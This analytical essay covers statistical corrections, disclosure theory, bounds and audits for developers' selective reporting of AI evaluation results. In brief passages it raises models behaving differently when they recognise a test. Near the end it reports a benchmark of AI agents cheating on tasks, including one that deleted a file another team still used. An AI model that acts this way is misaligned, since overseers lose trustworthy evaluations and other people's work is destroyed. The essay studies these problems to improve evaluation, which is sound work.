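If results were published regardless of outcome, a significant result followed by an insignificant one should be just as common as the reverse, because both tests measure the same thing with the same kind of error. If an outsider reran a developer's published evaluations and found 30 passes that became failures but only three failures that became passes, the outsider could infer that passes were about ten times as likely as failures to be published, without knowing anything about the withheld tests.

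Andrews and Kasy applied this method to replications of 18 economics experiments. They estimated that insignificant results were only 2.9% as likely to be published as significant ones, with a standard error nearly as large as the estimate. After correction, 12 of the 18 confidence intervals included zero, up from two.

This method needs only published results, so it could be applied to the 180 pairs of developer and third-party scores that Reuel and colleagues collected. But those developers had supplied none of the basic settings, so a third party's worse prompt could again look like selective reporting. The method also depends on scores varying between runs. If a model gets nearly the same score every time, few results will cross the threshold in either direction, however many failures the developer has withheld.

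The second method uses differences in precision. If true effects are unrelated to a study's size, the results of small studies should be distributed like those of large ones, but with more noise. Selection then shows up as missing results among the small studies. For the economics experiments, this method gave an estimate of 3.8%, close to the one from replications.

The equivalent for AI would compare short benchmarks with long ones. At 50% accuracy, a score has a standard error of 5 points on 100 questions and 0.5 points on 10,000. But short benchmarks may also be harder, because questions that only experts can write are expensive, and low scores on them would then be due to difficulty rather than chance. The method also assumes that publication depends on the result divided by its standard error. This makes sense if the threshold is statistical significance, but less so if a developer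 is comparing its score with a competitor's.

Small samples also make the second method imprecise. When Andrews and Kasy applied it to 22 estimates of how deworming drugs affect children's weight, they estimated that insignificant results were 2.5 times as likely to be included as significant ones. The standard error was 1.9, so they drew no firm conclusion. An estimate from a system card with 20 results would be similarly imprecise.

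Both methods estimate only relative chances of publication, so neither can show how many tests a developer ran. Relative chances are enough to correct individual results if every kind of result has some chance of being published. In Andrews and Kasy's main example, where insignificant results are a tenth as likely to be published as significant ones, the correction reduces results just past the significance threshold the most and barely changes those far beyond it. Similarly, a score that barely exceeds a developer's publication threshold deserves more suspicion than one that exceeds it easily.

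Some selection leaves no trace in the published results. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) gives an example in which true effects follow a standard normal distribution and researchers report each result with a probability equal to the chance that its true effect is positive. The published results look exactly as they would if every true effect were positive and everyone reported honestly, yet a third of them come from negative effects. A developer could select results in a similar way without meaning to deceive, by publishing scores more readily when it believes they reflect real ability.

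### Heckman's two equations

The economist James Heckman proposed a model in the 1970s for cases where the analyst has a list of everything that could have been observed, including the items with missing results. One equation describes the score and the other describes publication:

- score = *m* + *u*
- the developer publishes if *g* + *v* is above zero.

Here *m* is the score expected from an evaluation's features, and *g* measures how strongly its features favour publication. The terms *u* and *v* are the parts that the features do not explain. They follow a joint normal distribution in which *u* has standard deviation σ, *v* has standard deviation 1, and their correlation is ρ. If ρ is positive, evaluations with unexpectedly good scores are more likely to appear. The average published score is then

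*m* + ρσ × λ(−*g*).

In Heckman's procedure, as Mai and colleagues describe it, the analyst first estimates each item's λ from the features that affect selection, then includes λ in the outcome equation. A λ close to zero means publication was almost certain, so selection hardly affected the score.

For this to work well, something must affect publication but not the score. Suppose a developer has two groups of 50 equally difficult evaluations. A page limit affects only the second group, so it publishes 40 results from the first and 10 from the second. The published averages are 65.5 and 76. At publication rates of 80% and 20%, λ is 0.35 and 1.40, so

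- *m* + 0.35 × ρσ = 65.5
- *m* + 1.40 × ρσ = 76.

Subtracting gives ρσ = 10, and *m* is therefore 62. The page limit works like an experiment because it changes how selective the developer is without changing the model's ability. Without it, any difference between the two groups might also affect their scores, and the analyst would have to rely on the assumed normal curve to separate selection from difficulty.

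Howe tried the model on AI benchmark results collected by the website Papers with Code. For each type of task, Howe took the eight datasets with the most reported results and modelled both the scores and whether each paper reported them. The data had no variable that affected reporting without also affecting scores. In eight of 13 fits, the estimated correlation reached its limit of 1 or −1, a common sign of this problem. Among the other fits, one pair of image-recognition datasets gave 0.87, which suggests that researchers reported unexpectedly good scores, while machine translation gave −0.90, which suggests the opposite. Howe presents these figures as a warning about the method, not as estimates of selection.

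Howe suggests two factors that might affect whether a score is reported without affecting the score itself: conference page limits and dataset release dates. Page limits are promising for academic papers, but system cards have no comparable limit. A benchmark released a week before a model may be missing because the developer had no time to run it. Newer benchmarks tend to be harder, though, so release date may also affect the score. An analyst could reduce this problem by comparing only benchmarks released within a few weeks of one another.

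The price of running an evaluation has a similar weakness. It affects whether a developer runs the test, but long, complicated tasks are both more expensive and harder, so price is also related to the pass rate. A lottery would avoid this problem if an outside body picked some evaluations at random and required the developer to publish their results. But a large enough random sample would give an estimate of the pass rate without Heckman's model.

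### BiasCorr

Heckman's method was designed for continuous outcomes. William Greene's extension handles other outcomes, such as passes and failures, by fitting both equations together. Mai and colleagues found that the extension barely helped a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories), because items with missing labels did not directly affect how it learned to predict the label.

BiasCorr, the method from Mai and colleagues, returns the unlabelled items to the training data. It trains one model on the labelled items to predict the missing labels, and another to estimate how likely each item was to have a label. A final classifier then trains on the real and predicted labels together, with the predicted ones weighted according to the average of that probability over the unlabelled items. Mai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the quantity this classifier minimises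 is less biased than in Greene's version, though some bias remains.

They tested it on three public datasets after hiding some of the labels. The table gives the share of new items that each classifier labelled correctly.

| Dataset | All labels available | Selection ignored | Greene's method | BiasCorr (four versions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer type | 86.6% | 62.4% | 62.9% | 69.8–85.8% |
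| Credit risk | 72.7% | 69.3% | 69.7% | 71.0–71.6% |
| Drug use | 69.1% | 66.8% | 66.7% | 67.4–69.2% |

The large gain on the first dataset came mostly from using a neural network to guess the labels. With a simpler program, BiasCorr reached only about 70%. The comparison does not include the neural network without the correction, so it is unclear how much the correction contributed.

The test also posed an easier problem than selective reporting does. Mai and colleagues hid labels according to recorded features (years of education, length of employment and a personality score), not according to the labels' own values. If a developer published only passes, the program that guesses labels would have no failures to learn from. It would label every missing result a pass, and BiasCorr would then reinforce the bias it is supposed to correct.

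### The best of several attempts

A developer that tests many versions of a model and publishes the highest score has no fixed threshold, because it publishes the best result even if that result is poor. Instead, the correction depends on the number of attempts, N. If all the versions are equally good and their scores differ only by independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation *s*, then

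expected published score = true score + *s* × *e*(N),

where *e*(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal curve.

| Number of versions | *e*(N) | Expected gain if *s* = 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 20 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 32 |

The row for 27 matches the number of private Meta versions that Singh and colleagues counted on Chatbot Arena. If N and *s* are known, an analyst can subtract the gain. When the best of ten equally good versions scores 1215 and *s* is 10, the corrected score is about 1200. This estimate is more precise than one ordinary score, because the highest of ten scores has a standard deviation of about 6 points across repeated tests, compared with 10 for a single score.

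In practice, versions differ in quality, so part of the gain is real. If the versions' true scores have a standard deviation *t*, the best score is expected to exceed the family's average by *e*(N) × √(*s*² + *t*²), and luck accounts for *s*²/(*s*² + *t*²) of that gain. With ten versions and both standard deviations at 10, the gain is about 22 points, of which 11 are luck. An analyst who assumed the versions were equally good would subtract 15 points and underestimate the chosen version's true score by about 4. With *t* at 25, the gain would be about 41 points but only 6 would be luck, so 15 would be far too much to subtract.

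How much to subtract also depends on which version the company releases. If it releases the winning version, the correction should remove only the part of the gain that came from luck. The correction should remove the whole gain if the company releases an ordinary version from the same family, because the winner's real advantage does not carry over to that version.

Errors are not always independent, either. When every version answers the same fixed set of questions, an easy set raises all their scores together without changing which one is highest. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the expected gain for equally good versions is half the figure in the table. The easy set still inflates the published score, and subtracting the expected gain doesn't remove that inflation.

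A secret N is a limited problem because the gain grows slowly as N increases. When *s* is 10, going from ten versions to 1,000 raises the gain from 15 to 32 points. An analyst who is confident that N lies between 10 and 1,000 therefore has a usable range for the gain if the versions are equal. The spread between versions is usually a bigger obstacle, because it can't be estimated from one published score. The company may also have tried several prompts or time limits for each version. These count as further attempts, though their errors are probably correlated.

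### How well the corrections have worked

Psychologists have compared selection models with results that were free of selective publication. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier study that compared a meta-analysis with a large multi-laboratory replication on each of 15 topics. The meta-analyses' estimates were, on average, nearly three times as large as the replications'. Three standard corrections, including a one-step selection model, did not bring them meaningfully closer.

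Li and colleagues suggest that the corrections may have failed because each had to estimate the strength of selection from the same small set of studies it was correcting. They instead assume a strength, guided by evidence from many other meta-analyses, and weight the results accordingly. This improved the prediction intervals in simulations and in forecasts of two large replications of infant research, but did not make them fully reliable. In one of the replications, too many results fell outside the intervals whichever method was used. This may be partly because the published experiments and the replications did not always use the same methods or participants.

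Analysts have no comparable body of evidence on AI developers from which to borrow a strength of selection, so they would have to estimate it from the published scores. This requires many results on a common scale, enough failures to estimate *w*, and a threshold that stays the same across evaluations and does not move in response to the correction. The 40 or so benchmark results published for Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 would be enough for the smaller of McShane and colleagues' simulations. But those simulated studies all measured one kind of effect against one standard of significance, whereas a developer may judge each benchmark against a different competitor.

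## Why evaluation suites violate the assumptions

Watson and colleagues had 13,533 published compounds, while a system card may report 20 evaluations. Evaluations overlap in what they measure, so the difference in information is even larger than the difference in counts. Developers also adapt what they publish to their readers, small changes to a test can reverse its outcome, and many safety claims depend on the worst result rather than the typical one.

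### Few results, and related ones

When results are correlated, each new one partly repeats the others. If every pair among *n* results has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

independent results. For 20 evaluations with a correlation of 0.5, this is 20/10.5, or about two. Publishing more would hardly help, because the formula never rises above 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

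Compounds are correlated too, since chemists make them in families, but compounds from different families have much less in common. As an invented example, suppose the 13,533 compounds came in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family and none between families. They would still count as about 2,460 independent compounds.

Benchmarks can be more closely related than in the example. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) studied 12 benchmarks from a leaderboard on which a single organisation runs every test. Among the 96 model configurations with all 12 scores, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.79. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) estimated the number of independent measures in a set of benchmarks. Six benchmarks would count as one measure if they ranked models identically, and as six if their scores were unrelated. The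 six on the Open LLM Leaderboard counted as 1.7. Subject labels were a poor guide to this overlap, since the 14 subjects in the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, from biology to economics, counted as only 1.1.

These correlations are high partly because newer models do better on almost everything. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor behind the scores. Someone reading a single system card already knows how new the model is, so the relevant correlation is the one that remains after accounting for release date. It measures whether a model that beats expectations on one test tends to beat them on others, and it is probably lower. If it were 0.1, the 20 evaluations would be equivalent to about seven independent ones.

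Even that would make the drug-screening adjustment much less precise. In the earlier illustration, 20 published passes put the cap on the base rate between 26% and 51%. With only seven results' worth of information, the range would widen to between 23% and 74%.

But if a withheld benchmark nearly duplicates a published one, an analyst can predict its score, so the developer hides little by leaving it out. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) found that two, six and eight components, respectively, explained 90% of the variation in three tables of benchmark scores. Overlap between benchmarks therefore harms score prediction much less than it harms methods that rely on the number or spread of results, such as fitting a truncated curve.

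But a surprising failure would fall mostly within the 10% of variation that the components leave unexplained. Correlations also depend on which models an analyst compares. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of about 0.5 between a mathematics benchmark and a reasoning benchmark across 4,576 models, but −0.64 within a selected group of 188. If a model in the selected group scored high on one benchmark, an analyst using the 0.5 correlation would predict a high score on the other, when a low one was more likely.

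### Why silence does not always mean bad news

Threshold models treat the publication threshold as a fixed property of the developer. But a developer can decide whether to publish a score by comparing what readers would think with and without it, in which case the threshold depends on the readers.

Economists call such choices voluntary disclosure. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that sellers should reveal even unfavorable information if disclosure is free and truthful and everyone knows the seller has the information. Suppose each developer's score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and readers know the developer has it. If readers assumed that silent developers averaged 50, every developer with a higher score would publish. The silent ones would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This would continue until only developers with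 a score of zero had no reason to publish. Readers could then treat silence as a score of zero, so selective reporting would hide nothing.

The argument fails when readers don't know whether the developer has a result. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used this kind of uncertainty to explain why managers withhold information that would affect their company's share price. A company with bad news can pass for one with no news. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that buyers would then be wrong to assume the worst about every silent seller, because some have nothing to disclose. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) shows that this leads to partial disclosure, in which companies publish the better news and withhold the rest.

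To see where the line falls, suppose there is an even chance that the developer ran the test. Let *t* be the score at which it is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. Half of all developers have no result, and their models average 50. A further share of *t*/200 have a result below *t*, and these average *t*/2. At the point of indifference, readers' estimate for a silent developer equals *t*:

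(0.5 × 50 + (*t*/200) × (*t*/2)) / (0.5 + *t*/200) = *t*.

The solution is about 41, so developers withhold scores below 41 and publish the rest. The next table repeats the calculation for other probabilities that the developer ran the test, assuming readers know that probability.

| Chance that the developer ran the test | Scores withheld | Share of silent developers that are hiding a score |
|---|---|---|
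| 10% | Below 49 | 5% |
| 50% | Below 41 | 29% |
| 90% | Below 24 | 68% |
| 99% | Below 9 | 90% |

The threshold for publishing a score depends on what readers believe, so it can change even if the models stay the same. Suppose a benchmark becomes so standard that readers raise their estimate of the chance that a developer ran it from 50% to 90%. Developers then start publishing scores between 24 and 41, and the average published score falls from 71 to 62. An analyst who still assumed a threshold of 41 would mistake this for a decline in ability. A widely used correction could also move the threshold by changing what readers infer from a missing score.

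The uncertainty Dye described is common in AI evaluation. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, found that 10 of the 12 organisations the Indian government supports to build AI models had published no standard benchmark results in the areas the study covered. The public record does not show whether they had run such benchmarks.

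A model may even lack a reported score on a test it would do well on. The leading international models in the same comparison had no reported scores on MMLU or the mathematics test MATH-500, probably because both tests are now too easy to distinguish between the best models. An analyst who treated every missing score as a likely failure would penalise these models on tests they would almost certainly pass.

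Some developers' policies preserve this uncertainty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one company's plan to share information with governments if a model reaches a critical capability. The company decides what to share and does not commit to publishing its evaluation reports.

### Penalties and the incentive to test

Readers could respond by penalising developers that withhold results, but this can discourage testing. In the even-chance example, a developer that runs the test can publish a good score and hide a bad one. Readers' estimate of its model will then average about 59, compared with 41 if it does not run the test, a gain of about 17 points before rounding. If a rule forces developers to publish every result, and readers can see who ran the test, this benefit disappears for developers that can't predict their scores, because the average is 50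 with or without testing. A developer that expects a below-average score would prefer not to run the test, unless readers also held the missing test against it.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* identifies a similar trade-off for outside reviews. Developers may be more willing to host reviewers if less of the review becomes public. But if nothing becomes public, outsiders can't judge the review's quality, and the developer faces no public pressure to fix what the reviewers found.

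Developers test partly for the sake of their reputation, but also to find faults before customers do and to get the benchmark scores they need to guide training. The risk is greatest for tests that have little commercial use and could produce an embarrassing result, including many tests of social impacts and hazards.

### Choosing the best of many results

A developer with many results can fill the system card with its best ones instead of staying silent. Suppose a strong model has a 70% chance of passing each test, a weak model has a 30% chance, and the developer publishes three passes. If the developer ran only three tests, a strong model would be about 13 times as likely as a weak one to produce this record. If it ran 10 and chose three passes, the ratio would fall to 1.6. If it ran 50, either model would almost certainly pass at least three, so the published record would not help distinguish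 them.

Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, studied this situation in a laboratory. A sender saw a hidden value and up to 50 pieces of evidence about it, and could choose at most one or three of them to show a receiver, but could not fake any. The receiver then guessed the value. The receiver did best if the guess was accurate, and the sender did best if it was high.

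Senders showed more favourable evidence when they had more to choose from. Receivers became more sceptical as the pool grew, but still guessed too high in all six versions of the experiment. They made similar-sized mistakes about missing evidence and about cherry-picked evidence, but cherry-picking distorted their guesses more overall because it was much more common. Farina and colleagues point out that requiring senders to use all of their slots would achieve little when the pool is large, because senders already fill them with good evidence.

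These receivers knew how much evidence the sender had. Readers of a system card usually don't know how many evaluations the developer ran, so they may find it even harder to judge how much to discount the published scores.

Other experiments suggest that people do not infer enough from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback. Readers of system cards rarely get such feedback, because withheld scores seldom become public.

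In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders had either one or two attributes they could disclose. Those with two disclosed more unfavourable information because they expected that revealing only one would make receivers suspicious of the other, but receivers did not become more suspicious. A developer that publishes its capability scores but not its safety scores might escape suspicion in the same way, although participants in a short game are not regulators or professional buyers.

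The best reply to the strategic objection is that strategic behaviour is at least predictable. An analyst who knows a developer's incentives can calculate its threshold, as in the even-chance example, instead of assuming one. Laboratory results give this some support. In every version of the experiment that Farina and colleagues ran, the largest group of senders behaved roughly as the theory predicts. However, a smaller group avoided showing flattering evidence when the hidden value was low, apparently because they disliked deceiving people. The analyst also needs to know the chance that the developer ran each test and the range of scores that readers expected, and outsiders seldom know either. The analyst would also misinterpret every score that was missing for non-strategic reasons, such as a test being too expensive to run.

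### Similar tests with different outcomes

The drug-screening adjustment relies on similar items giving similar results. Activity cliffs, where a small change to a compound removes its effect, are exceptions, and AI evaluations have comparable ones.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 families of four easy questions. Each family has an original question and three close variants, which might rename an object, reorder the clauses or change a picture's layout. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Eighteen models answered every question six times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but their estimated chance of getting 16 attempts in a row right, four on each question in a family, averaged only 86%.

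GPT-6.2 Astra, the most reliable model, failed more often across variants of a question than across repeated attempts at the same one. It answered 97.8% of single attempts correctly and had a 97.5% chance of answering the same question correctly four times running, so repetition made almost no difference. Its chance of answering all four questions in a family correctly was 92.4%. If its results on the four questions were independent, that chance would be about 90% (0.975⁴), so passing one question was only slightly informative about its variants. Other models were less consistent from one attempt to the next. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions it sometimes got wrong.

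For the 12 best models, the correlation between results within a family was only 0.09 to 0.20. If the correlation were 0.15 and the failure rate were 5% (an invented figure), failing one question would raise the chance of failing a variant from 5% to about 19%, while passing it would lower the chance only to about 4%. Someone who sees only published passes would therefore learn very little about where the failures are, even among tests that look almost identical to the published ones.

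A model's settings can also change its result on the same test. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a 68% chance of getting a whole family right with maximum reasoning effort and a 35% chance with little reasoning effort.

These figures may not generalize to typical benchmarks. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions and variants that at least one model in an earlier group had failed, so sudden failures are probably more common in their collection than among ordinary questions. Most of the wrong answers also involved misreading images. A typical benchmark averages over hundreds of questions, so surprises on individual questions largely cancel out, which helps explain how two large benchmarks can rank models almost identically even though a model's results on two similar questions are only weakly related.

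Averaging protects less when a few items decide the result, as in a hazard test that a model fails by giving one set of working instructions. Averaging also fails when a score is near a threshold, where a difference of a point or two turns a pass into a failure.

More hopefully, models tend to fail the same questions. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models failed that variant in 78 of 108 attempts, but failed the other three only 11 times in total. An analyst who compared the four questions by content would expect similar results on all of them, whereas other models' answers would show which one was hard. This strengthens the case for measuring the distance between tests by other models' scores, where those exist.

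### The worst failure

A drug company wants the best compound in a collection, and the published malaria data include the most potent compounds the screen found, so an analyst can study the end of the distribution that matters. A safety claim often depends on the worst result in a suite. Published passes come from the favourable end, but a regulator worried about a catastrophic failure needs to know about the worst results.

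The worst failure would be hard to rule out even without selective reporting. If a model passes 20 tests chosen at random from a large collection, the failure rate across the collection could plausibly be as high as 14%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 random tests with no failures. When the developer chooses which passes to publish, the 14% limit no longer applies.

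Correcting the pass rate does not solve this problem. In a suite of 1,000 evaluations, an error of one percentage point amounts to 10 evaluations, any of which could be the failure that matters.

Dunn and Beltran describe a further problem with using distance to judge risk. Of two compounds equally unlike anything in the data, one may come from an area that chemists never explored and the other from an area that they repeatedly abandoned after warning signs. Similarly, a developer might never have considered one missing evaluation but have dropped another after a worrying trial run. Even if both were the same distance from the nearest published pass, the second would be much more likely to be a failure. Dunn and Beltran call the absence of recorded failures "a blind spot, not a safe zone". They add that a method whose stated uncertainty is right on average can still be wrong for the groups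 that selection has left with few results.

Some safety claims depend on how often a model fails rather than on the worst case. For someone who wants to know how often a chatbot gives poor medical advice, a corrected rate is better than a raw one. An auditor can also use corrections to decide where to look first. Finding one serious failure there would refute a claim that the model has none, while a run of passes would only make the claim more plausible.

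### Passes that mismeasure

Corrections for missing results also assume that the published results are right. Suppose a model meets the standard on 60 of 100 safety tests, but the scoring correctly passes only 95% of those 60 and wrongly passes 20% of the other 40. The model will then pass 57 + 8 = 65 tests. A correction that recovered every missing result would still give 65% instead of the true 60%.

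Many tests may not be valid. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 53% gave any evidence that they measured what they were supposed to measure. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. One, who worked on mental health, said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counts as harm. The interviewees from industry based their own safety decisions on internal tests, user logs and feedback rather than published benchmarks. Five interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest that companies may trust their internal tests more than published ones.

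A model might also behave differently because it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) recommends using game theory to examine whether evaluation results support the safety claims based on them. If a model passes only when it recognises a test, publishing all of its results would not reveal the problem.

### The assumptions side by side

The malaria screen did not meet every condition either, but it came much closer than a typical evaluation suite does.

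| Assumption | Malaria screen | Developer's evaluation suite |
|---|---|---|
| There are many separate results | 13,533 compounds, related mainly within families | Often 20 to 40 scores, many of them closely related |
| Results share one scale and a known threshold | Yes | No; each test has its own scale, and the threshold is usually secret |
| The number tested is known | Yes, 1,985,056 | Rarely, and there is no agreed way to count |
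| The choice of what to test does not depend on expected results | Largely, since the company screened its whole library | Doubtful, since developers can often forecast scores |
| Every pass appears in the record | Yes | No |
| Some failures appear in the record | No | Sometimes |
| The publication rule does not depend on readers | Probably, since one cut-off applied to the whole release | No, if developers anticipate how readers will react |
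| The unlabelled pool resembles what was tested | Doubtful, since it came from a vendor's catalogue | Doubtful, since no standard catalogue exists |
| Similar items give similar results | Often, apart from activity cliffs | Often for large benchmarks, much less for single questions |
| The published results cover the end of the range that matters | Yes, the most potent compounds | Not for claims about the worst failure |
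| A published pass is a real pass | Usually, with some false positives | Uncertain, especially for safety tests |

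## Bounds on the true result, and the disclosures that narrow them

An analyst who can't defend the assumptions behind a correction can still work out which true results are possible. Manski's method is to fill in the missing results twice, once with the worst values they could have and once with the best. In the 50-evaluation case, the developer published 20 passes. The pass rate is 40% if the other 30 evaluations were all failures and 100% if they were all passes. The true rate must lie between these bounds, whatever the developer's reasons for publishing only those 20. Dunn and Beltran suggest that such a range may be preferable to a poorly supported estimate when some results had little or no chance of being published.

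### Worst and best cases

For a pass rate, the distance between the bounds equals the share of results that are missing, here 60 percentage points. Narrowing the range without further assumptions requires more information about the missing results.

The bounds on an average also depend on the scale. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and the 20 published ones average 90, for a total of 1,800. The average over all 50 scores would be 1,800/50 = 36 if the other 30 were all zero, and 4,800/50 = 96 if they were all 100. If the developer confirms that every withheld score was below 70, the upper bound falls to 78. On a scale without limits, such as the ratings on Chatbot Arena, the average has no bounds, because a single missing value could be arbitrarily low or high.

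The median could be anywhere from 0 to 100, because more than half of the 50 scores are missing.

If the developer doesn't say how many evaluations it ran, the lower bound on the pass rate is 20 divided by an unknown total. That is 40% for 50 evaluations, 10% for 200 and 1% for 2,000, so without a limit on the total the lower bound falls towards zero. The upper bound stays at 100%. Even a rough limit on the total helps. If an auditor could establish that the developer ran at most 100 evaluations, the pass rate would have to be at least 20%.

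These ranges are often too wide to show which model is better, but they can change a decision. Suppose a second developer also runs 50 evaluations and publishes 45 results, 36 of them passes. Its published pass rate is 80%, against 100% for the first developer. Its true pass rate must lie between 72% and 82%, while the first developer's could be as low as 40%. Although the ranges overlap, a buyer who needs a model that passes at least 70% of the suite can safely choose the second developer's model.

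An analyst can also narrow the range with a mild assumption instead of a full model of publication. For a product announcement, the analyst can reasonably assume that the withheld scores are no better on average than the published ones. This lowers the upper bound on the average from 96 to 90. It doesn't change the bounds on the pass rate, because every published result was a pass.

### How much worse the withheld results would have to be

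A reader often wants to know only whether a particular claim is true. Sensitivity analysis calculates how bad the missing results would have to be for the claim to be false. If the developer claims that its model passes at least 70% of the 50 evaluations, the model needs at least 35 passes. The 20 published results are all passes, so the claim is false if fewer than 15 of the 30 withheld results are passes.

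For averages, the calculation uses the gap between the average published score and the average withheld score:

true average = published average − (share withheld × gap).

Suppose the developer claims an average of at least 75. If the published average is 90 and 60% of results are withheld, the claim is false when the withheld scores average less than 65, a gap of more than 25 points. The next table repeats the calculation for developers that publish more or less of the same suite.

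| Results published out of 50 | Gap that would overturn the claim | Average of withheld scores at that gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 points | 71 |
| 20 | 25 points | 65 |
| 30 | 38 points | 53 |
| 40 | 75 points | 15 |
| 42 or more | None is large enough | The claim holds even if all are zero |

The analyst then has to judge whether such a gap is plausible. If the 50 scores follow a bell curve, the gap is largest when the developer published exactly the best 20, at about 1.6 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the gap could be at most 16 points and the claim would hold, but with a standard deviation of 20, the gap could reach 32 points and the claim could fail. The analyst would have to get the standard deviation from another source, such as a comparable model's complete results, because selection makes the published scores look less varied than the full set.

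*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* requires sensitivity analyses in trials of how AI affects people's performance. Developers could add one to a system card in a sentence or two if they also reported how many evaluations they ran. The analysis is trivial for a claim that the model has no severe failures, because a single withheld severe failure would disprove the claim.

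### A list of evaluations and a rule for publishing them

A list of every evaluation the developer ran is more useful than the total alone. Suppose the list contains 25 programming tests and 25 safety tests, and the developer published 18 programming passes and two safety passes. The programming pass rate lies between 72% and 100%, and the safety pass rate between 8% and 100%. The total alone would give only an overall range of 40% to 100%, which does not show this difference.

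Outsiders can also use the list to choose which tests to run themselves. If 20 of the 30 missing evaluations are public and the model passes eight of them, there are 28 known passes and ten unknown results. The pass rate must then lie between 56% and 76%, as long as the outsiders' settings give the same results as the developer's.

The list should also cover tests that the developer never finished. Dunn and Beltran propose that drug companies count the candidates at every stage and keep dated records of why each one dropped out. Suppose an AI developer considered 200 evaluations, started 80, finished 50 and published 20 passes. The pass rate is then at least 40% among the evaluations it finished, 25% among those it started and 10% among those it considered. With dates and reasons, a reader could tell whether the developer cancelled a test over its cost or abandoned it after poor early scores.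 But as Dunn and Beltran say of drug candidates, such records can't establish what the missing outcome would have been.

A publication rule can narrow the bounds more than a list can, if the developer fixes the rule before testing. Suppose an outside body picks 20 of the 50 evaluations at random, and the developer promises in advance to publish those 20 results whatever they are. If all 20 are passes, the true pass rate is very probably at least 90%, because if six or more of the 50 were failures, a random draw of 20 would rarely miss them all. If the developer could instead choose which 20 to publish after seeing the results, 20 passes would guarantee a true pass rate of only 40%.

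If the developer picks the 20 evaluations itself, even in advance, it can pick the ones it expects to pass. The results then describe only those 20. The promise is still useful, because everyone could see if a score were missing.

### Auditing a random sample

An auditor can also check the withheld results after the fact. Suppose the developer lists its 30 withheld evaluations, and the auditor draws six at random and finds three passes. If half of the withheld results are passes, there are 15 of them, and the overall pass rate is (20 + 15)/50 = 70%. The standard error is about 12 points:

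share withheld × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 6) = 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12.

The audit has found three more passes and three failures, so the pass rate is certainly between 46% and 94%. An exact calculation for six evaluations drawn from 30 gives a 95% range of 50% to 90%. Larger audits are more precise. If half the results were again passes, the standard error would be about 6 points after checking 15 evaluations and 3 points after checking 24.

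| What a reader has besides the 20 published passes | Pass rate over the suite |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Above 0%, up to 100% |
| The total of 50 | 40% to 100% |
| The total, and an audit of six withheld results with three passes | 46% to 94% for certain; probably 50% to 90% |
| The total, and outsiders' results on 20 missing tests with eight passes | 56% to 76% |
| The total, and confirmation that every withheld result was a failure | 40% |
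| The total, and proof that a lottery chose the 20 in advance | Probably 90% to 100% |

The audit's estimate doesn't depend on assumptions about the developer's motives, because the auditor sets the chance of drawing each result. The audit can also supply the reporting probabilities used in weighting. However, the list must be complete, because the auditor can't draw an evaluation that the developer left off. An auditor could check the list against records that are harder to edit, such as logs of computer use or invoices from the companies that built the tests.

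A small audit is much less useful for finding rare, severe failures. If one of the 30 withheld results is a catastrophic failure, an audit of six will miss it 80% of the time. If there are three, the audit will miss all of them about half the time. If there is only one, the auditor would have to check 29 of the 30 results to have a 95% chance of finding it.

For a claim about the worst case, the auditor should choose some results by subject instead of drawing them all at random. The developer could also declare its worst result in each category of hazard. A true declaration would answer the question directly, and the auditor could disprove a false one by finding a single worse result. However, a small random audit would probably miss a concealed result, so deterring false declarations would depend largely on the penalty.

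### Giving every model the same tests

Another way to avoid selective reporting is to take the choice of results away from the developer. In a complete independent panel, an outside organisation gives every model the same tests and publishes every score. No scores are missing, so the worst and best cases are the same.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, is close to this design. Gray Swan writes its own benchmarks, runs new models on them after release and promises to publish every result. One of the 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks by giving 20 models the same 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉*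 (2026) reports cheating rates ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Chance still affects the scores. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. The test therefore can't reliably rank a model with a rate of 3% against one with 5%, although it clearly separates both from one with 50%.

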